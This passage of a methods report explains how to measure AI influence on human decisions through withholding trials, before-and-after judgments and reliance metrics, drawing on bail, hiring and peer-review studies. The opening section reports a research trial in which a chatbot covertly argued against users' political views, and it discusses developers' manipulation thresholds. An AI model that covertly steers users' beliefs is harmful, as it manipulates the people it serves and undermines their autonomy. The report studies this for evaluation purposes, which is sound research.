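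A chatbot's influence also depends heavily on how it tries to persuade people. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports an experiment with 3,160 people in which a chatbot covertly argued against users' views on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. After eight weeks, this had moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points after a single conversation in which the chatbot was openly persuasive.

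One likely reason for the gap is that a covert chatbot that waits for a topic to arise may get few chances to argue about it. Another is that a model in an open conversation can make its whole case and answer objections. Either way, the result is evidence against the common worry that an assistant could quietly shift its users' politics through everyday use, at least over eight weeks and on one policy, but not against the worry that a model could persuade people by arguing openly.

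### From a trial to a threshold

To decide whether a model with these results had reached the manipulation level in its framework, Google DeepMind would have to interpret them. The 21-point change looks like a substantial change in beliefs, and the 1-point change does not. The framework refers to change "over the course of interactions with the model", which covers both a single long argument and months of small nudges. The company would have to decide which of the two resembles the misuse it is worried about.

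It would also need evidence about behaviour, because the wording is "beliefs *and* behavior". A participant can move 21 points on a survey about economic policy and still vote the same way. Measuring donations comes closer to meeting this requirement, but a small gift to charity is not obviously a high-stakes context. Researchers can't ethically try to manipulate people into ruinous investments or political violence, so they have to study milder acts and extrapolate. Nobody has shown how well an effect on a small donation predicts an effect on a decision that could ruin someone.

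Trial participants also differ from the people a framework covers. Researchers usually pay them, and someone paid to finish a conversation will sit through arguments that an ordinary user would stop reading after a minute. Persuasion trials may therefore overstate influence. Uplift trials can instead understate uplift, since a paid novice has less reason to persist than someone determined to cause harm.

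A trial's results also depend on the participants' skill with the model. If novices ask vague questions or give up after one poor answer, the trial measures their use of the model more than the model's capability. Google DeepMind acknowledges that others may put far more effort into drawing out a model's capabilities than its own evaluators do, and it calls for caution for this reason. In its evaluations, it tries to supply the extra tools and computing power that a determined user might have. Training participants to use the model well would also help a trial show what such a user could achieve. Removing the model's safeguards for the trial would help too, because the thresholds concern what a model could do without them.

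An employer testing the hiring tool, by contrast, wants to know how its recommendations affect recruiters as they normally work, including those who barely glance at them. A capability test needs people to use the system as well as they can, but coaching recruiters to do so would spoil the employer's measurement of influence. A null result with ordinary users is therefore good evidence for the employer but weak evidence that a model falls short of a capability threshold.

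Even a perfect trial would not settle whether a model had crossed most of these thresholds, because the companies have not said how much uplift is "significant", "meaningful" or "substantial". Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in much detail which evaluations will decide the matter. Google DeepMind says its assessments will often be partly subjective. A fixed number would have drawbacks, because it would suit only one test and one group of participants, it could become obsolete, and a developer could design a trial to stay just below it. But without a number, a developer that wants to release a model can look at the result first and then decide it is too small to matter.

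Two of the three companies do give numbers for AI research itself. OpenAI's "Critical" level for self-improvement includes a model that achieves a model generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and sustains that pace for several months. Anthropic's threshold includes a doubling of the rate of AI progress, relative to both the rate it would expect and the fastest sustained rate without significant help from AI. It must also be plausible that automation, rather than more staff or computing power, caused much of the doubling.

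Researchers can randomly give AI to some novices and withhold it from others, but they can't observe Anthropic developing the same models without AI. The company has to estimate from past trends how fast progress would otherwise have been, and its conclusion about whether the rate has doubled can be no more accurate than that estimate.

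## Randomly withholding the AI's output

An employer can randomly choose the cases in which a recruiter sees an AI tool's recommendation and hide it in the rest. This is a withholding trial, the most direct way to measure how much an AI output shifts final decisions.

### Running the trial

In the hiring example, the employer would take five steps:

1. Write down the final decision and the comparison condition. Here the decision is whether the recruiter invites the applicant to an interview, and the comparison condition is the same screen without a recommendation.
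2. Compute the recommendation for all 1,000 applications and store it. Without a stored recommendation, the employer can't tell whether a decision in the hidden group agreed with the tool.
3. Let software choose 500 applications at random and show the recommendation only for those. The recruiter should have no say in the choice.
4. Record each decision before anyone learns the hidden recommendation. A recruiter who could look it up and then revise the decision would have used the tool in both groups.
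5. Compare the two agreement rates, keeping every application in the group to which the software assigned it.

The last step matters if, for example, the recruiter asks a colleague to look up the hidden recommendation for a few difficult applications. If the employer drops those applications from the analysis, only the hidden group loses its hardest cases, so the two groups are no longer alike. Keeping those applications in the hidden group makes the measured effect slightly too small, which is a more predictable error.

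People may also behave differently because they know they are in a trial. If the recruiter works harder, this affects both groups and mostly cancels out. But if the recruiter suspects that the employer is checking for blind deference and starts to scrutinise the recommendations, this affects only the group where they are shown. The employer can check for this by comparing the agreement rate in that group with its records from before the trial, when the recruiter saw every recommendation. If both rates are 90%, there is little sign of a change. If the rate has dropped from 90% to 86%, the trial probably understates the tool's normal influence.

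### How many cases a trial needs

With 500 applications in each group, the recruiter agrees with the tool in 450 cases where the recommendation is visible and 420 where it is hidden. The difference is 6 percentage points. Its standard error, which describes how much the difference would vary by chance from one trial to the next, is

√(0.90 × 0.10 / 500 + 0.84 × 0.16 / 500) ≈ 0.021, or 2.1 points.

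The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, from about 1.8 to 10.2 points. The employer can be fairly confident that the recommendations influence the recruiter, but the net gain could be as small as 18 matches per 1,000 applications or as large as 102.

The employer should work out the number of cases before the trial starts. The usual aim is 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of a statistically significant result if the effect is as large as expected. The number of cases needed in each group is then

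(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.90 × 0.10 + 0.84 × 0.16) / 0.06² ≈ 490.

The 1.96 comes from the 95% confidence level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The effect is squared in the denominator, so detecting a small effect takes a large sample. If the recommendation raised agreement only from 84% to 87%, the employer would need about 2,160 applications in each group. A trial with 500 in each group that found no significant effect would therefore be weak evidence that the tool's influence is trivial.

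Withholding a useful tool also disadvantages the people whose cases are in the hidden group. How serious this is depends on whether anyone knows the tool is useful, and often nobody does until there has been a trial. Hiding a tool, such as an alert that a hospital patient is deteriorating, is hard to defend if there is already good evidence that it prevents serious harm. A hospital could instead compare two versions of the alert, or introduce it on different wards in a random order so that every ward gets it eventually.

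An employer can also hide fewer than half of the recommendations. If it hides 20% of them, it needs about 1,710 applications for 80% power, compared with 980 for an even split, but only about 340 applicants would have their recommendation hidden, down from 490. A large employer that is reluctant to withhold recommendations may prefer this design.

### The Dane County trial

Imai, Jiang and colleagues ran the best-known withholding trial, which tested the Public Safety Assessment in bail decisions in Dane County (*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, 2020). The assessment uses a person's age and criminal history to score three risks: missing court, committing a new crime and committing a new violent crime. Separate rules turn the scores into a recommendation.

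Court staff calculated the assessment in every case but gave the judge a printout of it only if the case number was even. A clerk assigned the numbers in sequence and nobody else knew which were coming up, so prosecutors could not choose which group a case went into. The judge always had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest, and sometimes heard from the lawyers about the defendant's job, family and ties to the area.

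The trial assigned cases for 30 months, from mid-2017 to the end of 2019, but the published analyses use interim data on 1,891 first arrests from the first 12 months. The intervals below come from the published counts.

| | Assessment hidden (943 cases) | Assessment shown (948 cases) | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release without cash bail | 74.8% | 74.4% | −0.4 (−4.3 to 3.5) |
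| Cash bail below $1,000 | 14.0% | 13.7% | −0.3 (−3.4 to 2.8) |
| Cash bail of $1,000 or more | 11.2% | 11.9% | +0.7 (−2.2 to 3.6) |
| Decision agrees with the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% | +5.6 (1.6 to 9.7) |

The first three rows barely differ because changes in opposite directions nearly cancelled out. A withholding trial should therefore use agreement as its main measure, or report results separately for each type of recommendation. An employer that compared only the number of interviews with and without its tool could miss the tool's influence.

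Effects can also cancel out between groups. Imai and colleagues found suggestive evidence that the assessment made the judge more lenient towards women, and stricter towards men whom it rated as risky. In the raw counts, the share of women released without cash bail rose from 79% to 84% when the judge saw the assessment, while the share of men fell from 74% to 72%. Neither change is statistically significant, partly because the data include only 400 women. Researchers who compare enough subgroups will find some differences by chance, so they should choose the important subgroups before the trial.

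### Comparing the judge, the judge with AI and AI alone

Ben-Michael and colleagues used the same data to compare three ways of deciding: the judge alone, the judge with the assessment, and the assessment alone. A decision can err by imposing needless cash bail or by releasing someone who then causes trouble, but a court can observe only the second kind of error.

Randomisation avoids this problem when researchers compare the judge alone with the judge using the assessment. People who would cause no trouble if released make up about the same share of both groups. If the judge released more of them in one group, fewer of them in that group faced needless bail. Researchers can therefore estimate the difference in needless bail without identifying individual cases. In Dane County, neither kind of error changed significantly.

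The assessment never decided a case by itself, so the data give only a range of possible error rates for the third option, following the assessment automatically. The range was narrow enough to show that this option would have led to substantially more needless bail, especially for non-white people. Whether that makes it worse overall depends on how bad one thinks needless bail is compared with wrongly releasing someone. When the concern was missed court dates, the judge alone was clearly better if needless bail was considered at least 1.63 times as bad as wrongful release. For new violent crime, the threshold was only 0.35.

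This comparison doesn't require the judge to see the tool's output, so researchers can also test systems that the court never used. Ben-Michael and colleagues gave the same background information to Llama 3, an open language model from Meta, and asked it to choose between cash bail and release. Llama 3 was also harsher than the judge and would have imposed more needless bail. It is far weaker than current models, so this result is weak evidence of how they would do.

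The analysis also suggested that, with new crime as the outcome, the assessment was worth showing only for the riskiest people, those with fairly high scores and a warning of violence. Doing so would have lowered the error rate by only about one percentage point compared with never showing the assessment. For most people in the hidden group, then, there is no sign that withholding the assessment led to worse decisions.

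### The Utah trial and triage scores

The Utah trial that *Triage Score* draws on was much larger, with 9,855 first-arrest cases. It randomized defendants instead of cases, so that someone arrested twice stayed in the same group and a judge could not remember an assessment from the first case and use it in a second case where it was withheld. The table comes from the published percentages.

| | Assessment hidden | Assessment shown |
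|---|---|---|
| Judge releases without cash bail, all cases | 18% | 24% |
| Where the assessment recommends release | 20% | 28% |
| Where the assessment does not recommend release | 15% | 16% |
| Decision agrees with the recommendation | 42% | 48% |

The 6-point rise in agreement has a 95% interval of roughly 4 to 8 points. In Utah, judges released more people when the assessment recommended release, and hardly changed their decisions when it did not. The assessment therefore visibly raised the overall release rate, unlike in Dane County, where the changes cancelled out.

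The same rise in agreement can also reflect very different levels of deference. Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, model a judge's "responsiveness" as the probability of following the tool when it disagrees with what the judge would have done anyway. In their model people only ever move towards the tool's advice. On that assumption, one can estimate average responsiveness by dividing the rise in agreement by the rate of disagreement when the output is hidden:

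| | Disagreement when hidden | Rise in agreement | Responsiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring example | 16% | 6 points | 38% |
| Dane County | 30% | 5.6 points | 19% |
| Utah | 58% | 6 points | 10% |

The recruiter gives way in more than a third of disagreements, but Utah's judges do so in only a tenth. If the employer changed its tool to disagree with the recruiter more often, the tool's influence could grow well beyond 6 points, or it might not grow at all, because the recruiter could find the new recommendations less convincing.

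A trial can establish that judges released more people because of the assessment, but someone still has to decide whether that is good. In *Triage Score*, Imai and colleagues argue that ordinary risk scores are a poor guide here because they predict only what would happen if the judge released the person. They distinguish four kinds of defendant by what would happen under each decision:

- "safe" defendants, who would not be rearrested either way
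- "preventable" cases, where cash bail would prevent a rearrest
- "backlash" cases, where cash bail would cause one
- "hopeless" cases, where a rearrest would follow either way.

An ordinary risk score doesn't distinguish preventable cases from hopeless ones, although cash bail helps only in the preventable ones. A triage score would estimate how likely a defendant is to be of each kind. The paper uses this idea to evaluate the judges' decisions with and without the assessment, but it doesn't build a triage score for courts. The evaluation counts cash bail and new crimes as losses and adds a penalty for regret, such as when a judge imposes bail on someone who would have been safe without it.

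The more harmful one considers cash bail, the wider the range of other assumptions under which the judges did better with the assessment, because it led them to release more people. The most detailed part of the analysis, which searches for the best possible decision rule, also assumes that nothing outside the recorded information affected both the judge's decision and the defendant's later behaviour. Randomisation doesn't guarantee this, but it is more plausible in Utah than in most courts because the judges worked from paper files that the researchers obtained.

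### When the tool influences the hidden cases

The judge in Dane County decided cases one after another and saw the assessment in about half of them. Raji and Liu point out that people like to be consistent. A judge who sees the assessment only half the time might carry the tool's patterns over to the hidden cases, which is the spillover described earlier, or might ignore the assessment altogether. Either way, the trial would find too small an effect.

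In one of their models, the judge follows the tool only after seeing its output in more than a certain share of past cases, say 60%. An experiment that shows the output in half of all cases would find almost no effect, yet the judge would always follow the tool once the court showed its output in every case.

Experience can also make people less responsive to a tool. A judge may start to discount warnings if there are too many to act on, or may lose trust in the tool after seeing it make mistakes. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025), a study of college advising, warns that if a tool starts to raise more false alarms after a trial, advisers may rely on it less than they did during the trial. A trial result therefore applies to the version of the tool and the level of exposure that were tested.

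Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance, most of them in medicine, and found that only 51 dealt with changes in behaviour over repeated use. They define four separate effects that a single number would combine. They apply these to outcomes such as patients' health, but the same comparisons work for agreement with a tool.

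To illustrate, suppose that a recruiter who had never used the hiring tool would agree with it 80% of the time, and 85% of the time on first seeing a recommendation. An experienced user agrees 90% of the time when the recommendation is visible and 84% when it is hidden, as in the example. (The 80% and 85% are invented for this illustration.)

| Effect | Comparison | In the illustration |
|---|---|---|
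| Global | Always having the tool, compared with never having it | 90% − 80% = 10 points |
| Immediate | Having the tool for the first time, compared with never having it | 85% − 80% = 5 points |
| Habituation | Always having the tool, compared with having it for the first time | 90% − 85% = 5 points |
| Skilling | Losing the tool after always having it, compared with never having it | 84% − 80% = 4 points |

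The global effect is the sum of the immediate effect and habituation. The withholding trial measures only the immediate effect, the 6 points between 90% and 84%. It misses the 4 points that come from habits the recruiter picked up from earlier recommendations and now applies without seeing new ones. Hiding tomorrow's recommendations would therefore change the employer's hiring by 6 points, but its hiring would differ by 10 points if it had never bought the tool.

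If a recruiter's trust in the tool grows during a trial, the tool's average effect over the whole period will be too low for the end and too high for the beginning. An employer should at least report the effect separately for early and late cases. A rising effect would suggest growing deference, though it could also mean that the recruiter has learned when the tool is reliable.

Spillover may not always be large. According to Wang and Baiocchi, the Dane County researchers tested for it and found no evidence, but acknowledged that their test might have been too weak to detect it.

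### Randomising people or offices

The usual way to prevent this kind of spillover is to randomise the decision-makers. Some recruiters always see recommendations and others never do, so those in the second group can't learn from experience what the tool tends to recommend. If they might still hear this from colleagues, the employer can randomise whole offices.

| What the employer randomises | Main advantage | Main drawback |
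|---|---|---|
| Cases | Needs the fewest cases and works with a single recruiter | Recruiters can apply what they have learned to hidden cases |
| Recruiters | Keeps recruiters in the hidden group from using the tool | Needs many recruiters, because they differ from one another |
| Offices | Also limits what recruiters learn from colleagues | Needs many offices, which differ in applicants as well as recruiters |

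Randomising people requires more cases because decisions by the same person resemble each other. Statisticians account for this by multiplying the sample size by 1 + (m − 1) × ρ, where m is the number of cases per person and ρ is the share of the variation that comes from differences between people. Suppose each recruiter handles 50 applications and ρ is 0.05. The multiplier is then 3.45, so each group needs 34 recruiters and about 1,690 applications instead of 490. An employer with only one recruiter can't use this method.

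A compromise is to randomise in two stages. Raji and Liu suggest borrowing a design from economics, in which researchers first randomly assign each decision-maker a share of cases to see with the tool's output, such as 25%, 50% or 100%. They then randomly choose which cases make up that share. If recruiters with a higher share follow the recommendations more often when they see them, seeing the output more often is changing their behaviour.

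Wang and Baiocchi propose a more elaborate design to separate their four effects. Some decision-makers always have the tool, some never have it, and others either gain it or lose it at staggered dates. Comparing someone who gains the tool in March with someone who has had it since January shows the effect of habituation, and comparing someone who loses it in March with someone who never had it shows the skilling effect. This design gives less precise estimates for the same number of people. To estimate only the global effect, giving the tool to one random group and not the other can be more efficient.

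### When people use AI anyway

Randomising people works only if they keep to their assignment, and a large trial suggests that many don't. Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, studied reviewers for the machine learning conference ICML, which received over 24,000 papers. They randomly assigned a subset of papers and reviewers to one of two policies. One banned reviewers from using language models at all. The other allowed them to use the models to understand papers and polish their own text, but not to judge a paper or draft a review.

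The policy made almost no difference to the final decisions. The conference accepted 27.0% of papers under one policy and 26.5% under the other. Reviews under the permissive policy were 5.5–7% longer.

In an anonymous survey, however, 22.5% of reviewers under the ban said they had used a language model. Under the permissive policy, 91.5% said they had used one, and 36.5% reported at least one use that the policy forbade. The trial is therefore good evidence about the effect of a ban, but weaker evidence about the effect of AI. If the survey answers are representative of the reviewers in the trial, AI use differed by 69 percentage points between the two policies instead of 100, so comparing the policies would understate any effect that AI had.

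An employer could easily run into the same problem. A recruiter who no longer sees the tool's recommendation may paste the application into a chatbot. The trial would still measure the effect of showing the tool's recommendation, but relative to a recruiter who uses another AI. To make a claim about AI assistance in general, the employer would have to prevent this or at least measure how often it happens.

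### Following the influence to the final decision

Sometimes the people who see an AI output don't make the final decision. In *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*, Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025) tested an AI system that gave reviewers at another conference, ICLR, private feedback on their vague, mistaken or unprofessional comments. Reviewers could revise their reviews or ignore the feedback. Other people decided which papers to accept, and the feedback played no direct part in those decisions.

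The researchers randomly divided the papers into three equal groups, in which none, half or all of the reviews would receive feedback. In total, they selected 22,467 reviews for feedback and left 22,364 without it. Reviewers updated 26.6% of the reviews that received feedback and 9.4% of those in the control group, a gap of 17 percentage points.

That comparison somewhat overstates the effect of being selected. The system sent no feedback on 3,521 of the selected reviews, mostly because they were already good. The 26.6% excludes these reviews, while the control group includes reviews of the same quality. Even if reviewers had updated none of the 3,521, the rate among all selected reviews would be 22.4%, or 13 points above the control group, so the feedback clearly influenced what reviewers did.

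Little of this influence was visible in the conference's acceptance decisions. The acceptance rate was 32.3% for papers with at least one review selected for feedback and 30.8% for papers with none, a difference that was not statistically significant. If the three groups were equal in size, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from about −0.3 to 3.3 percentage points, so the trial can't rule out a modest effect on acceptance. Any effect of giving feedback on all of a paper's reviews would also be harder to detect, because half of the papers in the feedback group had feedback on only some of their reviews.

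This system changed many reviews, but the researchers could not show that it changed which papers the conference accepted, so whether it "influenced the decision" depends on which decision one means. Similarly, an employer whose tool advises a junior recruiter, who then advises a manager, should record both people's decisions. If the employer measures only the recruiter's, it may overstate the tool's influence on hiring, because the manager's own judgment may remove most of that influence.

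## Comparing a person's judgment before and after seeing the AI's advice

A withholding trial compares different cases, so it can't show whether the 6-point rise in the hiring example came from 60 changed decisions or 140. An employer can get closer to an answer by having the recruiter record a judgment of each application before seeing the tool's recommendation and a final judgment after.

Psychologists call this two-step design the judge-advisor system, and it is the most common design in laboratory research on AI advice. Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 studies of how well people use such advice in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* and found that 20 asked participants to decide both before and after seeing it. Most studies recruited laypeople or online crowd workers, so the effect sizes may differ for professionals.

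### Counting switches

For yes-or-no decisions, the usual measure is the switch rate, the share of initial disagreements in which the person changes to the AI's recommendation. In *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, for example, 410 people judged which of two countries had the larger or smaller population. They then saw an answer labelled as ChatGPT's and could change their own. (The answers really came from the choices of earlier participants.)

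Suppose that the recruiter's first judgment matches the tool in 840 of the 1,000 applications and the final judgment matches it in 900. The records would show which of these two histories lay behind the rise:

| | 60 decisions change | 140 decisions change |
|---|---|---|
| Recruiter moves to the tool's recommendation | 60 of 160 disagreements | 100 of 160 disagreements |
| Recruiter moves away from it | 0 of 840 agreements | 40 of 840 agreements |
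| Switch rate | 38% | 63% |
| Share of all decisions that change | 6% | 14% |

The last two rows are easy to confuse. Raees and Papangelis define a "switch fraction" as the share of all decisions that people change, which would be 6% or 14% here. The switch rate is calculated only over disagreements, as is the responsiveness estimated earlier from withholding trials.

### Weight of advice

When the judgment is a number, researchers can measure how far it moves. Suppose the recruiter scores an applicant 60 out of 100, sees that the tool's score is 80, and settles on 70. The weight of advice is

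(final − first) / (advice − first) = (70 − 60) / (80 − 60) = 0.5.

A weight of 0 means that the recruiter ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means that the recruiter adopted it completely.

The weight measures a change in judgment, which may not change the final decision. If the employer interviews everyone who scores at least 65, raising an applicant's score from 60 to 70 gets them an interview, but if the pass mark is 75, the same change doesn't affect the decision.

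An average weight can also hide very different behaviour. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* (Love, Gronau and colleagues, 2024) explains that an average of 0.3 could come from someone who always moves 30% of the way towards the advice, or from someone who ignores it 70% of the time and adopts it fully the other 30%. If a recruiter's first scores are 60, the advice is 80 and the pass mark is 70, always moving 30% of the way gives a final score of 66 and never changes a decision. A recruiter who follows the second pattern changes 30% of decisions.

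Soll and Larrick found that weights clustered at 0, 0.5 and 1, which suggests a mixture of strategies. Love and colleagues later had 89 people repeatedly estimate the proportions of blue and orange in a display, and found that averaging was the most common strategy. A study should therefore report the whole distribution of weights as well as the average.

### Where the ratio breaks down

If the advice equals the first judgment, the denominator is zero and the weight is undefined. If the two are close, a small change in the final judgment produces an extreme value. A recruiter who starts at 60, sees advice of 61 and settles on 65 has a weight of 5.

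Weights can fall outside the range from 0 to 1 even when the gap is large. With a first score of 60 and advice of 80, a final score of 90 gives a weight of 1.5 and a final score of 50 gives −0.5. Researchers often cut such values back to 1 or 0, but setting a negative weight to 0 hides the advice's influence on a recruiter who moved away from it.

How researchers handle these problems can change which adviser seems most influential. Liu and Sinchaisri (2026), in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, asked 69 people to play city managers and forecast figures such as the number of applications for a municipal grant. The advice consisted of numbers that the researchers had fixed beforehand and labelled as coming from an employer's AI system ("enterprise AI"), a personal AI assistant or a human expert. They summarised the same rounds in two ways:

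| Label on the advice | Average weight of advice | Single weight fitted to all rounds (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Enterprise AI | 0.38 | 0.65 (0.42–0.79) |
| Personal AI | 0.41 | 0.55 (0.36–0.70) |
| Human expert | 0.44 | 0.55 (0.37–0.71) |

The enterprise AI ranks last by one measure and first by the other, but the differences between advisers are well within the uncertainty. For the averages, Liu and Sinchaisri dropped rounds in which the advice was less than five units from the first forecast and limited weights to between 0 and 1. Other cut-offs barely changed the results. The fitted weight needs no such exclusions, but each round influences it in proportion to the square of the gap between the advice and the first forecast. If someone ignores advice that is 10 units away and moves 80 units towards advice that is 100 units away, the average weight is 0.4 and the fitted weight is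 0.79.

Fu and Hanaki (2024), in *Do people rely on ChatGPT more than their peers*, measured whether people used advice at all separately from how much weight they gave it. A larger gap between a person's initial judgment and the advice made them more likely to use the advice but reduced the weight they gave it. A single ratio would combine these opposite effects.

Neither the ratio nor the switch rate measures the effect of advice that confirms the recruiter's first judgment. In 840 of the 1,000 applications, the recommendation matches that judgment, and seeing it may make the recruiter more confident. The added confidence can matter later, for example if the recruiter skips a reference check or defends the decision more firmly to a manager. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), a study of advice from several AI systems, measures some of this effect by asking participants how confident they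 are before and after the advice.

### How the first judgment affects the final one

Recruiters normally see the tool's recommendation from the start. Having them write down their own view first commits them to that view and makes them think about the application before the recommendation can influence them. Both effects could make the measured influence smaller than in ordinary use, where a recommendation seen early can act as an anchor.

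The bias can also go the other way and overstate the tool's influence. A recruiter who knows that a second chance is coming may put little effort into the first judgment, and then appear to lean heavily on the tool. Paying for accuracy helps if the payment covers both judgments. Fu and Hanaki based each participant's bonus on one of their first or final answers, drawn at random, so both kinds counted equally. In Liu and Sinchaisri's game, the first forecast counted for only a quarter of each round's score.

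People may also change their minds because they look again. If a second look without advice would have led the recruiter to switch in 10 of the 160 disagreements, then only 50 of the 60 switches are due to the recommendation, and the switch rate it causes is 31% instead of 38%. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025) controls for this in an experiment where language models receive the advice. In one condition, the advice is blank and the model's first answer is hidden, so any change in its answer comes from randomness or small differences in the prompt. Researchers can't hide a person's first answer from them, but they can ask for a second judgment without giving advice.

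Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, added a group without advice to a two-step experiment. Participants decided how much of a possible £97 lottery prize to give to charity. Some first stated a preference and then discussed it with ChatGPT-5.5 or another person, while others decided without advice. Final donations averaged £25.80 after talking to the AI, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 without advice. None of the differences was statistically significant, but the figures are compatible with the AI reducing donations by up to about £10. Participants had rated the AI's advice as much more convincing than the human advice, but ratings of how convincing advice is are a poor substitute for measuring what people do.

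The group without advice stated no first preference, so any difference between it and the other groups could reflect the advice, the act of committing to a preference, or both. Confirmation may also have been common, because the AI affirmed what the participant was doing in 87% of conversations.

### Whether the influence was warranted

A high switch rate is good if the AI is usually right when it disagrees with the person, and bad if it is usually wrong. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, therefore use two ratios:

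- **Relative AI reliance** is the share of cases in which the person switches to the AI's answer, among those where the person starts out wrong and the AI is right.
- **Relative self-reliance** is the share of cases in which the person keeps the first answer, among those where the person starts out right and the AI is wrong.

Suppose the tool is right in 100 of the 160 disagreements and the recruiter is right in the other 60. (These numbers and the split below are invented.) The recruiter switches 60 times, 45 correctly and 15 wrongly. Relative AI reliance is 45/100 = 45%, and relative self-reliance is (60 − 15)/60 = 75%. The recommendations add a net 30 correct decisions. If 30 of the switches had been correct and 30 wrong, the switch rate would still be 38%, but the net gain would be zero.

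Both ratios leave out cases where the person and the AI agree from the start. According to Raees and Papangelis, a more traditional approach counts every acceptance of wrong advice as over-reliance, even when the person had already made the same mistake. The over-reliance count therefore includes errors the AI didn't cause.

Schemmer and colleagues tested their measure on 200 people who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Half of the AI's answers were wrong by design. Without explanations, relative AI reliance was 30% and relative self-reliance was 72%. When the AI highlighted the words behind its prediction, the figures were 39% and 69%. Only the rise in relative AI reliance was statistically significant, and it barely met the threshold.

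A relative self-reliance of 72% means that people switched to wrong advice 28% of the time, almost as often as they switched to correct advice (30%). They seem to have been reluctant to switch and to have had little ability to tell good advice from bad, although the researchers concluded from the 72% that people could recognise wrong advice fairly well. Zhang (2023), in *Taking Advice from ChatGPT*, found something similar with an early GPT model. Across 2,828 multiple-choice questions, 118 students did not give significantly more weight to correct advice than to incorrect advice.

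In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) distinguish following an AI too often or too rarely from following it in the wrong cases. They define reliance as the switch rate, the probability that the final decision matches the AI's advice when that advice differs from the person's own judgment. They then compare the person with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information.

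Suppose that 100 of the disagreements are about technical jobs, where the tool is right 80 times, and 60 are about sales jobs, where it is right 20 times. The ideal decision-maker would follow the tool for technical jobs and the recruiter for sales jobs.

| How the 160 disagreements are settled | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Always follow the tool (baseline) | 100 |
| Ideal decision-maker (benchmark) | 120 |
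| Ideal decision-maker who may follow the tool only 60 times | 96 |
| The recruiter, who also follows it 60 times | 90 |

The two losses are fractions of the gap between the benchmark and the baseline:

- Reliance loss = (120 − 96) / (120 − 100) = 1.2
- Discrimination loss = (96 − 90) / (120 − 100) = 0.3

The recruiter makes 30 fewer correct decisions than the ideal decision-maker, 24 from following the tool too rarely and six from following it in the wrong cases. This recruiter would benefit most from following the tool more often on technical jobs.

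The main problem can differ between experiments. When Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment by Bansal and colleagues on law school admission questions, they found that participants followed the AI more often than they should have, but that this lowered their performance only slightly. Most of the lost performance came from accepting the AI's advice on the wrong questions, so a general warning to trust it less would hardly have helped.

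All these measures require a correct answer, which an employer doesn't have for rejected applicants because it never sees how they would have performed. Moral questions may have no agreed answer. Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, instead tested whether people respond to the quality of an AI's reasons. Advice on everyday dilemmas was no more persuasive with good reasons than with none, though absurd reasons may have made it less persuasive. If good reasons add nothing, people are probably deferring to the advice rather than weighing the arguments for it.

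### Typical weights, and more than one adviser

According to Love and colleagues, studies using the two-step design typically report an average weight of about 0.3. Liu and Sinchaisri's experiment found somewhat higher averages of 0.38 and 0.41 for advice labelled as AI, but people still moved less than halfway from their own forecast to the advice on average. Fu and Hanaki found that students trying to detect AI-written news gave more weight to advice from GPT-4 than to advice from other students. Such weights depend on the task, the adviser and the person's confidence, so an employer can't apply a weight measured in a laboratory to its own recruiters.

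Many people now have more than one AI adviser. A recruiter might see the employer's recommendation and then ask a personal chatbot for a second opinion. In some rounds, Liu and Sinchaisri showed participants advice from both kinds of AI and estimated three weights that add up to 1:

final = 0.35 × first forecast + 0.37 × enterprise AI + 0.28 × personal AI.

If the recruiter combined scores in this way, a first score of 60, an enterprise AI score of 80 and a personal AI score of 50 would give a final score of 64.6. With the enterprise AI alone and its fitted weight of 0.65, the final score would be 73. If the pass mark were 70, the applicant would miss an interview because of the personal AI. An employer that ignored the personal AI would underestimate the enterprise AI's influence on the recruiter.

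Researchers can estimate a separate weight for each adviser only if the two advisers differ often enough. If both systems run on the same underlying model and nearly always give the same score, researchers can't tell from the data which of them influenced the recruiter.

The weights also apply only when people see the advice. When participants had to type a four-character code to see the personal AI's forecast, they saw it in 51% of rounds. With a ten-character code and only eight seconds to enter it, they saw it in 20% of rounds. If people who saw the advice gave it a weight of 0.28, its average weight across all rounds would be about 0.14 with the short code and 0.06 with the long one.

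### Choosing between the two designs

The two-step design is more precise than a withholding trial because it compares two judgments of the same application. With 1,000 applications, the standard error of the 6-point rise would be about 0.8 points if 60 decisions changed and 1.2 points if 140 did, compared with 2.1 points in the withholding trial. The design therefore suits an employer with few cases. It also suits tools that would be hard to justify withholding, since the decision-maker sees the advice before every final decision.

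Comparing judgments before and after the AI's advice can't replace withholding the advice to measure how a tool influences people in ordinary use, because recruiters don't normally record a first judgment. The comparison also doesn't work for a filter or summary that determines what the recruiter reads, unless the recruiter reads all the applications first.

An employer can check whether recording a first judgment distorts the result by using the two-step design for a random half of applications and showing the recommendation from the start for the other half. If the recruiter's final decisions matched the recommendation 87% of the time in the two-step half and 90% in the other, the two-step design would understate the 6-point effect by half. Detecting this 3-point difference with 80% power would take about 1,770 applications in each half.

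## Changing what the AI says to measure anchoring

An employer can change a tool's output, rather than hide it, and see whether people's judgments change too. The method comes from research on anchoring, the tendency of people's judgments to shift toward a number or suggestion they have already seen.

### The wheel and the dice

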